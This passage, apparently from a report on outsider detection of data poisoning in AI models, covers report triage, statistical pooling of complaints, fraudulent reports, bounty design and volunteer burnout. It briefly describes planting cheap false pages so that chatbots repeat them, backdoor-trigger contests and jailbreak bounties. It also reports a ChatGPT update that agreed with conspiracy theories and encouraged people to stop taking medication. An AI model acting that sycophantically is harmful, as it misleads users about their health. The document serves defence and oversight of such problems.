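By 2025, the rewards were probably a smaller expense for curl than the time its team spent reviewing reports. Its bounty paid an average of about $1,150 per confirmed flaw. If 5% of reports are confirmed, the lowest estimate of review time is 30 hours per confirmed flaw, which costs $1,200 if an hour of the team's time is worth $40.

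When a larger share of reports is confirmed, each flaw takes less work to find, but the number of reports can still overload a team. At two reports a week, curl's team would have spent 3 to 24 person-hours a week on sorting. At April's rate of one every 20 hours, it would have spent about 13 to 101. A full week at October's peak of ten a day would have taken 105 to 840 person-hours, or up to 120 hours for each member of a seven-person team.

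A quick first check can save much of this time. Suppose one person spends 15 minutes on each of 100 reports, five of which are real, and passes 20 to the full team. The first check takes 25 hours and the full reviews take 30 to 240. If all five real cases are among the 20, finding each one takes 11 to 53 person-hours, compared with 30 to 240 if the team fully reviewed all 100 reports. The saving depends on the first person not rejecting real cases, so someone else should regularly recheck a random sample of the rejected reports.

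Reproducing a chatbot's answers takes many runs, but if a report includes the exact prompts, the team can automate most of those runs and have a person label the answers. For ordinary bugs, Google now prefers concise reports that contain only a way to reproduce the bug and whatever else helps to "validate and route the issue", according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026).

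### Pooling weak reports

Some real cases of poisoning will produce only weak reports. A user who complains that a chatbot "keeps pushing one brand of kettle" has given little evidence of poisoning, and the team may not be able to reproduce the behavior. Twenty similar complaints in a week would be harder to dismiss.

Suppose a topic normally draws two reports a week and that people report independently of each other. The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, gives the chance of exactly k reports in a week:

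P(k) = e⁻² × 2ᵏ ÷ k!

The chance of nine or more reports is 1 minus the sum of the chances of zero to eight reports, or about 0.00024 (1 in 4,200).

Nine reports therefore look like strong evidence if the team is watching only one topic. But a team watching 1,000 topics like this should expect 1,000 × 0.00024 = 0.24 false alarms a week, or roughly one every four weeks, even if nobody has poisoned anything. Raising the threshold for each topic slightly makes false alarms much rarer. With a threshold of ten reports, the team should expect about one every five months, and with eleven, less than one every two years.

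Real topics are more complicated because some are much more popular than others, and the team will want to check the totals every day. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) describes a method that deals with both problems. Dai, Gradu and colleagues developed it to find groups of people whom a system harms unusually often, but it could also work for topics. The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of all users. If kettles normally make up 0.1% of a chatbot's conversations, the team could test whether they make up more than twice that share of the reports.

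One version of the test works like a series of bets. It starts with an imaginary $1 for each group and bets part of it on the next report coming from that group. After each report, it multiplies the money by:

1 + λ(x − βμ)

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, μ is the group's normal share, β is the multiple being tested (2 in the kettle example), and λ sets the size of the bet. If the group's true share of reports is no more than β times normal, the bets don't make money on average. The chance of ever turning $1 into $290 is then at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, a threshold of $290 keeps the chance of any false alarm at 10% or less, however often the team checks the reports. For 1,000 topics, the threshold would be $10,000.

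Dai and colleagues tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They tested for twice the normal share, and the method flagged men aged 18–29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12–17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Studies did not confirm until later that young men were most at risk. The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis.

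Smaller differences take far more reports to find. In simulations based on about 183,000 mortgage applicants in 115 groups, the betting test needed roughly 400 to 640 reports on average to detect a group with more than 1.2 times its normal share. Testing for a share more than 1.8 times normal took roughly 4,600 to 16,400. A popular chatbot might receive that many reports, but the maintainer of a public dataset almost certainly won't. A small team would do better to read its weak reports together once a week and look for pages, phrases or products that recur.

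Some groups also report problems more readily than others. If kettle buyers send in 1.75 times the normal share of reports, but are up to 1.25 times as likely as other users to report a problem, their rate of problems may be as low as 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the normal rate.

Dai, Raji and colleagues argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) that pooling reports helps only if someone acts on the result. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from looking at the complaints together. The people who run the vaccine database, by contrast, look for unusual totals and investigate them.

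In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update about a week after releasing it, because users had complained that it encouraged people to stop taking medication and agreed with conspiracy theories. Dai and colleagues suggest that Twitter helped by showing how many people had the same complaint. But social media mostly spreads problems that are funny or shocking. A false claim about a little-known kettle is neither, so a company needs its own way to notice when users report the same problem.

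A company is best placed to pool reports about its own chatbot, because it knows how often people discuss each topic and can fix what it finds. But it can also quietly ignore the results. An independent organisation can publish a pattern the company would rather hide, but it would have to use much less information to estimate how often people discuss each topic.

### False and coordinated reports

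The Poisson calculation fails if people don't report independently. Suppose the kettle topic still averages two reports a week, but they always arrive in threes because people encourage their friends to report. Three groups are then enough to produce nine reports, so the chance of getting nine or more in a week rises from 0.00024 to about 0.03. A team watching 1,000 topics would get around 30 false alarms a week instead of one a month.

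Nobody in this example is lying. A popular post or a volunteer meeting could have the same effect, and so could a public list of the most-reported topics, if people saw it and added their own complaints.

An attacker can trigger the alarm by opening nine accounts, perhaps to waste the team's time or to get a competitor's honest page blocked by reporting it as poisoned. Dai, Raji and colleagues call attempts to manipulate reports a serious concern and point to review bombing, in which crowds flood a product with hostile reviews.

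An attacker can also hide a real problem. Suppose someone sends eight false reports about kettles every week until the team accepts ten a week as normal. If the test is kept equally strict, the alarm threshold then rises from nine reports to 24. If the attacker then stops sending false reports and plants a page that produces 15 genuine complaints in a week, the alarm does not go off. The betting test has a similar weakness, because flooding the inbox with reports about other topics reduces the share that are about kettles.

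Even honest reports can mislead if they come from people other than those the test is meant to cover. In one mortgage simulation, the test was meant to detect unfair refusals of applicants with healthy finances, but applicants with poor finances reported refusals more often. When set to detect groups with 1.6 times their normal share of reports, the fastest test raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged first had a true risk only 5% above average.

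A team can make manipulation harder by counting each account once per topic, giving less weight to new accounts, and looking for copied wording or many reports within a few minutes. Asking "Where did you hear about this problem?" may reveal that 20 reports came from one forum post. The team should group those reports together but still read them, since the post could be right. It should also remove reports it knows to be false before calculating what is normal.

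None of these checks will stop a patient attacker with old accounts and varied wording. The best protection is to use pooled reports only to decide what to investigate. When the kettle topic sets off the alarm, the team runs its own neutral prompts and controls, whose results false reports can't change. If the reported answer doesn't recur, the team leaves the page alone. If it does, the team still has to check that the claim is false before blocking anything, because a competitor may have reported a real recall.

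## Paying for reports

For ordinary software, higher rewards bring in more reports of serious flaws, mostly from a small group of skilled people. Rewarding reports of poisoning is harder because poisoning can take months to prove, rival companies also benefit from each find, and anyone can plant a false page and then claim the reward for finding it.

### What bug hunters earn and want

Most bug hunters, who look for flaws in return for rewards, earn little. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) reviews a study of 61 programmes on HackerOne and one at Facebook. The 7% of participants who had sold at least ten bugs collected 39% of the bounties. The seven people in Facebook's top 1% averaged about $34,000 a year, and the six in HackerOne's top 1% averaged under $17,000. Trail of Bits, which itself sells security audits, argues that companies would do better to hire the best hunters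 as consultants.

Pay for the top hackers has risen since then. By 2023, thirty hackers had each made over a million dollars on the platform, according to HackerOne (2023). But HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* (2025) puts the average bounty at $1,090, and many submissions earn nothing. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* says the security company has paid for 1,343 (19%) of the 7,091 submissions to its public programme since 2017, at an average of about $450 each.

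Money is the main attraction of bug hunting, but learning comes close. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. They used the ratings to give each factor a weight, π. The chance that a hunter ranks factor j above factor k is then:

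πⱼ ÷ (πⱼ + πₖ)

Among the benefits, money had a weight of 0.191, learning 0.170 and reputation 0.048. A hunter would therefore rank money above learning about 53% of the time and above reputation about 80% of the time.

The hunters' biggest complaint was slow or missing replies, followed by disappointing verdicts. Five of the 24 interviewees suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying them. When choosing a programme, hunters cared more about its scope (which products and flaws it covers) than about the reward. A poisoning programme would struggle on all these points, because verdicts would be slow and the scope hard to define. However, the survey mostly reached young men who were already hunting bugs, so it provides little evidence of what would persuade a Wikipedia editor or an ordinary chatbot user to send a report.

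### Do higher rewards bring better reports?

In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 bugs from 487 researchers.

The total number of bugs rose by about 13 a month, or 37%, but the evidence that the rewards caused this was inconclusive. The effect was clearer for bugs that reviewers marked as exceptionally well reported, which went from 1.5 to 4.7 a month while the average payment for them rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. Their elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in payment, was 211% ÷ 157%, or about 1.3. For all bugs of high or critical severity, it was only 0.24. Google programmes that kept their old rewards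 saw no significant change.

The extra high-value bugs came from experienced researchers who switched to more valuable targets and from a few very productive newcomers, but the higher rewards did not attract more newcomers overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that reporters are either professionals, who respond to higher pay, or incidental reporters, who come across a flaw while using a product. Incidental reporters need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying them more than that has little effect.

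Outsiders may find much of the poisoning by accident. A large bounty might persuade professionals to scan thousands of model files, but it probably wouldn't make a kettle buyer more likely to report a model's false claim that a kettle was recalled. A short form and a quick reply might do more to encourage such reports.

The study's main analysis covers only the first six months after the change, and its authors worked for Google. The estimate of 1.3 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 5.39. *Hacking for Good*, a study of HackerOne data, found a much lower elasticity, between 0.1 and 0.2 for the typical hunter, which means that doubling a reward would bring in only 10–20% more reports. Both results could be right if higher rewards mainly lead hunters to put more effort into finding the most valuable bugs.

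Programmes that pay for reports also have to compete with newer ones for bug hunters. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 HackerOne programmes and found that discoveries fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. By that formula, the tenth week produces about 40% as many discoveries as the first, and the hundredth about 16%. New programmes also drew hunters away from older ones.

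A programme also works better if its rules are transparent and readable, according to a study of HackerOne policies by Laszka and colleagues, which Piao and colleagues cite.

### What AI companies have paid for

One of the best-documented AI bounties took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, and targeted OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open language model. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants produced 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. A panel from the institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged whether each flaw was important, had good evidence and contradicted the model's documentation.

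Many participants first submitted a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. The panel wanted evidence of a systematic failure, so it sent most of these reports back. To keep people interested, it then offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, and the panel stopped paying the smaller reward for them at the end of the first day. The early rejections and the later change frustrated one security engineer, but he went on to earn $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

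The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide the runs in which the model behaved well. Spot checks still found reports whose data didn't support their claims. A programme that pays for reports of poisoning could keep the same kind of record by giving hunters special test accounts. The record would show how often a false answer appears, but not where it came from.

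Other companies have paid mainly for jailbreaks and attacks on AI products. Anthropic expanded its jailbreak bounty in August 2024, with rewards of up to $15,000. In February 2025 it ran a public challenge in which 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get past a new set of safeguards. It paid $55,000, or about $15 for each hour participants spent, but all of it went to the four people who passed every level.

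OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. People had to apply or be invited. OpenAI's public safety bounty pays less, up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

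Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google's new AI programme pays up to $20,000 for a flaw, or $30,000 with bonuses. Google had paid over $430,000 for AI reports by October 2025, according to its *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. Black & White Path's *Google’s 15‑Year Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $81.6 Million, 2025 Rewards Jump 40%* puts Google's AI payments for all of 2025 at $890,000, about 5% of the $17.1 million it paid for all flaws that year. The two totals are hard to reconcile unless Google paid more than half of the $890,000 in the last three months of the year, or the larger total includes more kinds of report.

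AI flaws account for a small part of the bounty market. SecurityBrief US reports that companies paid over $2.1 million for them through HackerOne in a year. This was more than four times the previous year's total, but under 3% of the $81 million in total bounties that HackerOne (2025) announced.

Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes that publish their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty use the same rates for AI flaws as for other flaws, nine pay more for them than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four pay less.

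None of these totals lists poisoning separately, so it is unclear whether any company has paid an outsider for finding it. The closest comparison may be a 2024 contest in which Javier Rando, Florian Tramèr and colleagues put backdoors into five language models and offered prizes for finding the triggers. The organisers had planted the poison themselves, so they could check the entries without investigating anyone's training data.

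### Why poisoning is hard to price

Data poisoning is harder to confirm than a jailbreak, which a company can confirm by repeating it. If an outsider suspects that someone has poisoned a closed model's training data, only the company can confirm it, and it may have to retrain the model to be sure. The outsider could wait months for an answer and have no way to check it.

Suppose a hunter spends 20 hours investigating each suspicious answer, and one in ten turns out to be poisoning. Finding one case of poisoning then takes 200 hours on average. HackerOne's average bounty would pay the hunter $5.45 an hour, and OpenAI's $7,500 maximum would pay $37.50. Even the higher rate only suits someone who can afford nine unpaid investigations for each paid one.

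Paying in two stages would help. The company could pay part of the reward once it has reproduced the effect and the rest once it has found the cause. If it rejects the claim, an independent reviewer who has agreed to keep the data secret could check the decision. The review would add to the cost, but it would help reduce hunters' suspicion that companies reject valid reports to save money.

Many finds also benefit several rival companies at once. Suppose a poisoned public dataset would cost each of five AI companies $4,000, and it would take a $10,000 reward to get someone to find it. The reward is worth paying because the companies would save $20,000 between them, but no company would pay $10,000 alone to save itself $4,000. If they split the reward equally, each pays $2,000 to save $4,000. But a company that refuses to pay still benefits, and if three refuse, the other two would have to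 pay $5,000 each, which is more than the $4,000 each would save.

This problem mainly affects public web pages and open datasets. If someone has poisoned a company's private fine-tuning data, that company gets most of the benefit from finding the poisoned data, so it has good reason to pay for the search by itself.

### Planting poison to claim the reward

Anyone can publish a false web page, wait for a chatbot to repeat it and then report it for a reward, whereas a bug hunter usually can't add a flaw to Google's private code and then report it. Someone who planted the page would know exactly which question to ask and which page the answer came from, so the fraudulent report might look better than an honest one.

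It could also be very cheap. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm only $14 for the posts that got an invented subject into a chatbot's answers. If a company pays a reward of R, planting costs c, and the company catches a share q of the frauds, planting is profitable on average when:

(1 − q) × R > c

If the reward is $500 and planting costs $14, the company would have to catch more than 97% of planters to make planting unprofitable. Cutting the reward to $50 lowers that figure to 72%, but $50 may be too little for an honest report that took days to write. These figures hold only if a planter who gets caught loses just the reward. The risk of prosecution or a permanent ban would put some people off. A company could also require proof of identity before paying, though a planter can ask a friend to send in the report.

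Besides wasting the reward, the false page can mislead users before the planter reports it, and crawlers may copy it into other companies' training data. A badly designed bounty could therefore cause more poisoning than it finds.

### Other ways to pay

The simplest safeguard is to pay only for material that was online before the company announced the programme. An independent web archive or Wikipedia's edit history can show the date. Dates in a code repository are less reliable, because authors can set them to whatever they like. This rule costs little and stops people from planting new pages for the reward, although somebody who expects a programme could plant one in advance. It is unfair to hunters whose honest finds were never archived, and hunters earn nothing for reporting new poisoning, which may be the most urgent to remove. The rule suits a campaign of a few months better than a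 permanent programme, because the old material will run out.

Paying for methods avoids the problem of dates. A company could secretly poison some of its own test models, mix them with clean ones and reward whoever builds the best detector. It should subtract points for false alarms, or the winner may be a tool that flags everything. Entrants can't earn more by poisoning the web, and a good method can check many models. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* supports this approach for software. It describes an economic model, developed with researchers from MIT and Harvard, in which defenders shrank attackers' stock of secret flaws more efficiently by rewarding tools and techniques than by paying for individual flaws.

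Contests have their own drawbacks. The company has to build realistic tests, and a detector that finds the backdoors the company planted may miss a real attacker's. Contests also favour people with powerful computers and programming skills over people who know a language or subject well.

Those people could earn money by building datasets instead. For example, a company could pay a fixed fee for a checked list of fake news sites in Georgian, or for a collection of planted comments with archived copies. Paying per entry would encourage people to pad the list, perhaps with pages they had made themselves. A fixed fee and random checks would reduce that risk. The company would also have to check that the list didn't include honest sites that its author disliked.

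Automation makes paying per item even riskier. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) says that submitters said they had used AI in 16% of reports to the company's bounty program in late November 2025, and in about 66% by spring 2026. A bounty hunter with an AI agent could question chatbots continuously and submit every false answer as a separate find.

A retainer pays someone for their time, whether or not they find anything. Four people each watching sources for ten hours a week, 50 weeks a year, at $30 an hour would cost $60,000, as much as 55 average HackerOne bounties, and they might find nothing in a year. But watchers have little reason to plant poison, except to make themselves look useful. The company can check their work by adding harmless test items to private copies of the pages they review.

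Retainers are also fairer than bounties in one respect, because they provide a steady income. Data & Society's *Bounty everything* (2022) criticises bounty programmes for leaving hunters with the insecurity of gig work. But retainers only help the people chosen, and Trail of Bits points out that newcomers can't build a reputation if they need one to get invited. A company could reserve some retainers for people who have sent good reports without being paid.

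Grants suit a project with a clear end, such as searching one open dataset for suspicious repeated phrases. The study that Trail of Bits reviewed recommended paying talented researchers even if they found no bugs. A grant lets a researcher publish a negative result, which a bounty never rewards. The main risk is that the researcher does poor work or none, so it makes sense to pay in instalments. Applications take time to write and judge, and they favour people at universities who already know how to apply.

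Companies could share the cost of any of these schemes through a common fund. One precedent is the Internet Bug Bounty, which Facebook and Microsoft helped start in 2013 to reward people who find flaws in widely used software. A fund for poisoning could charge each member according to its revenue and let an independent panel choose what to pay for. Companies that don't join would still benefit, so the fund could encourage membership by giving members earlier access to detailed findings. Urgent warnings should still go to everyone affected, so that users aren't harmed because a company refused to join.

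Sharing the cost doesn't reduce the work of checking reports. The Internet Bug Bounty had temporarily stopped taking submissions by May 2026 as programmes struggled with AI-generated reports, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Finding more flaws also helps little if nobody can fix them. HackerOne (2026) reports that companies fix critical flaws 61% faster than two years earlier, yet the backlog of valid, unresolved findings has grown by 131%. A shared fund should therefore also pay the maintainers of public datasets to remove the poisoned data that hunters find.

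Public credit costs almost nothing and gives people much less reason to plant poison than money does, though someone who wants to be known as an expert might still do it. Bug hunters rank credit low, which suggests that it won't replace money for professionals. It may work better for students, academics and people who stumble on a problem. curl kept receiving good reports after it stopped paying. Programmes should let reporters stay anonymous, since someone who exposes a propaganda network may not want its owners to know their name.

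A company with $100,000 a year could spend $60,000 on the four watchers and $25,000 on a detection contest. It could use the remaining $15,000 to reward unusually helpful reports, without publishing a price or promising to pay. Honest reporters would find these rewards less predictable than a bounty, but the uncertainty could also discourage people from planting a page to collect a reward.

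## Keeping volunteers from burning out

Most outsiders who look for poisoning will never earn anything from it. The work also has no natural end, because somebody can plant a new page the day after volunteers get the last one removed. Nobody appears to have studied people who spend years watching for poisoning. The closest evidence comes from volunteers who moderate Reddit and Facebook groups, run Wikipedia and correct posts on X. Some of them keep going for many years, but a few people usually do most of the work, and groups struggle to replace those who leave.

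### How much volunteers do

*Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) uses private activity logs from 126 Reddit communities, covering more than 900 moderators and 800,000 actions, such as removing a comment or banning a user. The logs recorded only when each action ended, so the researchers used the time since the previous action as its length and treated any gap of over a minute as a break. They then used public activity figures to extend the result to all 21,522 active moderators on Reddit.

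They estimated that moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. At $20 an hour, the median rate for American freelancers doing similar work, that comes to:

466 × 365 × $20 = $3.4 million a year

The unpaid work recorded in Reddit moderators' logs was worth about 3% of the company's 2019 revenue. The true figure is higher, because the logs leave out time spent answering messages and discussing decisions. Similar logs would miss even more of the work on data poisoning, most of which is reading and testing.

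The typical moderator in the logs spent 10 seconds a day on recorded actions. The busiest tenth of moderators spent between 3 and 40 minutes a day and did 68% of the work. A group of 20 people watching for poisoning may therefore depend on two or three of them, and could lose much of its output when one of those leaves.

Wikipedia is the best evidence that volunteers can keep working over the long term. Its administrators are experienced volunteers who can delete articles and block users. Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026) reports that the English edition has just over 800 administrators, down from almost 1,800 in 2011, although the encyclopedia has kept growing.

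*Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decline in Wikipedia administrators to too little recruitment rather than burnout. The Wikimedia Foundation team studied records from 284 language editions, surveyed 805 current administrators and 2,244 editors who were eligible for the role, and interviewed 12 current and former administrators. Since 2018, the number of active administrators had fallen in 14 of the 21 editions that had the most. Departures had stayed fairly steady, but in ten of those 14 editions too few new administrators had joined to replace those who left.

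In the survey, 87% of administrators said they rarely or never thought about quitting. Surveying only people who stayed makes a job look more bearable, but the departure records don't have that bias and support the same conclusion. Among eligible editors who didn't want the role, 66% preferred to spend their time editing, 55% thought the work would take too long and 35% worried about conflict. A group that looks for data poisoning should therefore recruit all the time and let people try the work before they commit to it.

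### Too much work

AI has made it much faster to produce bad text but not much faster to check it. Sarah Gilbert studies online communities and moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer questions about history. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026), she writes that the moderators used to judge only whether an answer showed expertise, but now they also have to judge whether a person wrote it.

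The moderators sometimes ban real people by mistake, and some of them never come back. Members also accuse each other of using AI, and the accused are often genuine experts. People learning English and people with disabilities are accused disproportionately often. Volunteers who look for planted text could similarly harm honest people whose writing seems odd, and would then have to deal with the complaints.

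Wikipedia's volunteers started WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023. According to yam News, which reported on an interview with the project's co-founder Ellia Lebleu in October 2026, members look for suspicious phrases, check who added them and open the cited sources. In an article about a beetle, they found a passage citing real German and French sources that didn't support it, and the French one was about a different species. Software can suggest which articles to check, but even a very high score from an AI detector isn't enough to justify fast deletion.

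The project limits volunteers' work in two ways. A volunteer who can't finish a case can post it on a public noticeboard for others to take over. Administrators can also delete some AI-written articles without the usual long discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that editors wanted to remove bogus articles as quickly as people could generate them. A group that looks for data poisoning can copy the noticeboard, but it usually can't delete anything itself.

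A heavy workload is worse for someone who has nobody to share it with. In 2025, the non-profit IFTAS surveyed volunteer moderators on independent social networks. *Behind the Numbers* reports that more than half worked alone or in a very small team, and that one in five said the work had harmed their mental health. "There is no backup," one wrote. IFTAS raises money to help these moderators, so it has a reason to emphasise their problems, but the one-in-five figure has barely changed since 2023.

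Groups that look for data poisoning will also struggle with volume, since chatbots can produce far more doubtful answers than 20 people can test. Closing to new reports for a while may do less harm than volunteers fear. The curl project shut its inbox for a month, and no emergency followed.

### Disturbing material, conflict and harassment

Conflict within the team and lack of time seem to matter a great deal when volunteer moderators quit, although people often assume the cause is the horrible things they see. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *Why do volunteer content moderators quit?*, surveyed moderators of Facebook groups and Reddit communities. The moderators' distress came from struggles with other moderators, harmful behaviour by team leaders and too little time, and it was related to their reasons for quitting. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes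 lack of time and struggles with other moderators as the two main reasons in that survey. The survey can't prove that these problems made people leave, since someone who is already unhappy may quarrel more.

*It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025) reported a similar result from interviews with teenagers who moderate communities on the chat platform Discord. They most often mentioned the difficulty of fitting the work around the rest of their lives, followed by harmful content. Some senior moderators had coped by moving to roles that took less time and energy. These teenagers probably had more support than most, so others may find the work harder.

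Disturbing material still harms volunteers. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Volunteer content moderators are likely to experience burnout, new study suggests* (2023) quotes Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues comparing moderators to crisis hotline volunteers. In an experiment with over 300 experienced moderators, researchers tested whether looking at pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks would help. The pictures made little difference, and people who had moderated for longer had stronger negative reactions. Limiting exposure therefore seems safer than trying to treat its effects during breaks.

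Most poisoning work, such as reading 50 false claims about a kettle, isn't upsetting enough for volunteers to need counselling. The exceptions are reviewing violent propaganda and image datasets that may contain abuse material.

Conflict within the team is a more serious risk. Two careful people can read the same blog post and disagree about whether the author lied. In Asikin-Garmager and colleagues' survey of Wikipedia administrators, 96% had experienced conflict in the role, and 52% called policies for common conflicts an essential priority.

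The harassment volunteers face depends on whom they expose. A volunteer who reports the Tarnwick kettle post may get a rude email from the blogger, but one who exposes a state propaganda network could put relatives in danger. Members of a public campaign such as r/poison might also harass people who undo their work. Of the administrators surveyed, 69% reported abuse or harassment, and Techdirt notes that some Wikipedia volunteers outside the United States have gone to prison.

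A form can reduce the abuse that volunteers have to read. Researchers built AppealMod, which asks banned Reddit users for more information before a moderator sees their appeal. They tested it for four months in a community of over 29 million users. Many people with insincere or abusive appeals gave up, so moderators saw 30% of all appeals and less than 10% of the toxic ones. The moderators still granted about as many appeals as before. A group that reports data poisoning could use a similar form for people who object to a report about their page.

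### Silence

Volunteers also get discouraged when they can't tell whether their work has had any effect. The most data on this comes from Community Notes, a program on the social network X. Users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who normally disagree rate it as helpful.

Several analyses have measured how rarely this happens, including *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), Truong, Wu and colleagues' *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), and one by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, reported by Fortune (2025). The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* compared notes by people with notes by AI.

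| Source | Notes | Period | Share shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consensus Stability* | All | November 2022 to July 2024 | 10.0% |
| Truong and colleagues | All | March 2024 | 13.1% |
| Truong and colleagues | All | May 2025 | 8.2% |
| Fortune | English | 2023 | 9.5% |
| Fortune | English | Early 2025 | 4.9% |
| Fortune | Spanish | Early 2025 | 7.1%, up from 3.6% in 2023 |
| R Street Institute | Written by people | September 2025 to March 2026 | 8.9% |
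| R Street Institute | Written by AI | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% |

Even the notes that X shows may not stay up. Of the 43,782 shown in the first of these analyses, 30% later disappeared as more ratings came in. Most of the other notes never got a verdict. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) found in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* that 87% were still waiting for enough ratings from a sufficiently varied group of people.

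The programme has had about 40,000 active writers a month since the second half of 2024, but newcomers now leave sooner. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

Truong and colleagues cite evidence that people whose notes never appear are less likely to continue writing them. They may be discouraged because their notes weren't shown, or they may have been less committed from the start. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations. X gives each note a helpfulness score and normally shows it if the score reaches 0.4. First-time writers whose notes score just above 0.4 should be very similar to those whose notes score just below it, so a difference in what they do next probably comes from having their note shown.

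About 69% of writers whose first note fell just short of being shown went on to write another. Having the first note shown raised that by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the effect could be large or nonexistent. The test covers only the first note, so it is weak evidence about someone who has sent 30 reports and heard nothing. When X accidentally stopped showing notes for a short time in May 2025, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level, though some contributors may not have known about the fault.

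Lack of feedback is still likely to be the biggest problem for people who report poisoning, because they get even less of it than note writers. A note writer can look up a note's status at any time. Someone who reports a planted page can at least ask the chatbot again, but someone who reports poisoned weights may wait months for a new model and still not know whether the company acted on the report. Even paid bug hunters complain most about slow or missing replies.

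Staff inside technology companies see the same problem. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) quotes one employee as saying, "Content moderators don't feel they have a voice," and adds that the problem is worse for volunteers.

AI tools could help with the boring parts, but they may also take over the parts that people find rewarding. According to the news site Indicator, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator also reports that the number of contributors, notes and ratings fell in the three months after X launched its chatbot Grok, which users can ask to check a post. Nobody has shown that Grok caused the fall. A group that looks for data poisoning can reduce the risk of AI taking over the rewarding work by having software repeat the prompts while people choose the topics and judge the evidence.

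### Unpaid work for rich companies

Volunteers may question why they should check AI companies' products for free when those companies earn billions of dollars. Gilbert points out that volunteer moderators already add to the profits of commercial platforms, and that Reddit sells its data to OpenAI. A volunteer who removes planted comments from Reddit may therefore be improving Reddit's product and OpenAI's training data without being paid by either company. Free help could also give companies an excuse to hire fewer people.

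Volunteers have objected to such arrangements before. In 1999, moderators at the internet company AOL brought a class-action lawsuit over their treatment, and in 2015 Reddit moderators closed thousands of communities to the public to protest poor tools and support. Li and colleagues suggest moderators could use the value of their work to demand an equal amount of engineering time for better tools. They also propose independent "volunteer labor auditors" to measure the hours volunteers work.

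The main reply is that the public relies on these models too. If a chatbot gives users a false recall notice for a kettle, the maker loses sales and owners throw away good kettles, whether or not the chatbot's developer is harmed. Wikipedia's editors also help AI companies, but most of them would say they edit to give readers accurate information, not to work for OpenAI.

This reply works well for public sources and open models, where anyone can use the results. It is much weaker when a company asks volunteers to test a closed product, keeps the findings private and tells them nothing. Whether volunteers should be paid can reasonably depend on who controls the work. Volunteers who choose their own topics and publish what they find are doing a public service. If a company sets the topics, deadlines or quotas, it should pay them through a grant or retainer.

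### A plan for 20 volunteers

Every number in this plan is an assumption unless the text cites a source. After three months, a new group should replace these assumptions with numbers from its own records.

Each volunteer works three hours a week. The 20 people form four teams of five. Each team works for 12 weeks and then rests for four, and the teams stagger their breaks so that 15 people are always on duty:

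15 people × 3 hours = 45 hours a week

45 hours × 52 weeks = 2,340 hours a year, or 117 per volunteer

At $20 an hour, the rate Li and colleagues used, this work would be worth $46,800 a year. Three hours a week is about 26 minutes a day, which is a lot compared with the recorded time of even the busiest Reddit moderators. If people can manage only two hours, the group should cover a third less rather than ask its most enthusiastic members to do more.

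| Job | People on duty | Hours a week | Assumed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching pages | 8 | 24 | 200 pages at 6 minutes each, plus a second look at 20 of them at 12 minutes each |
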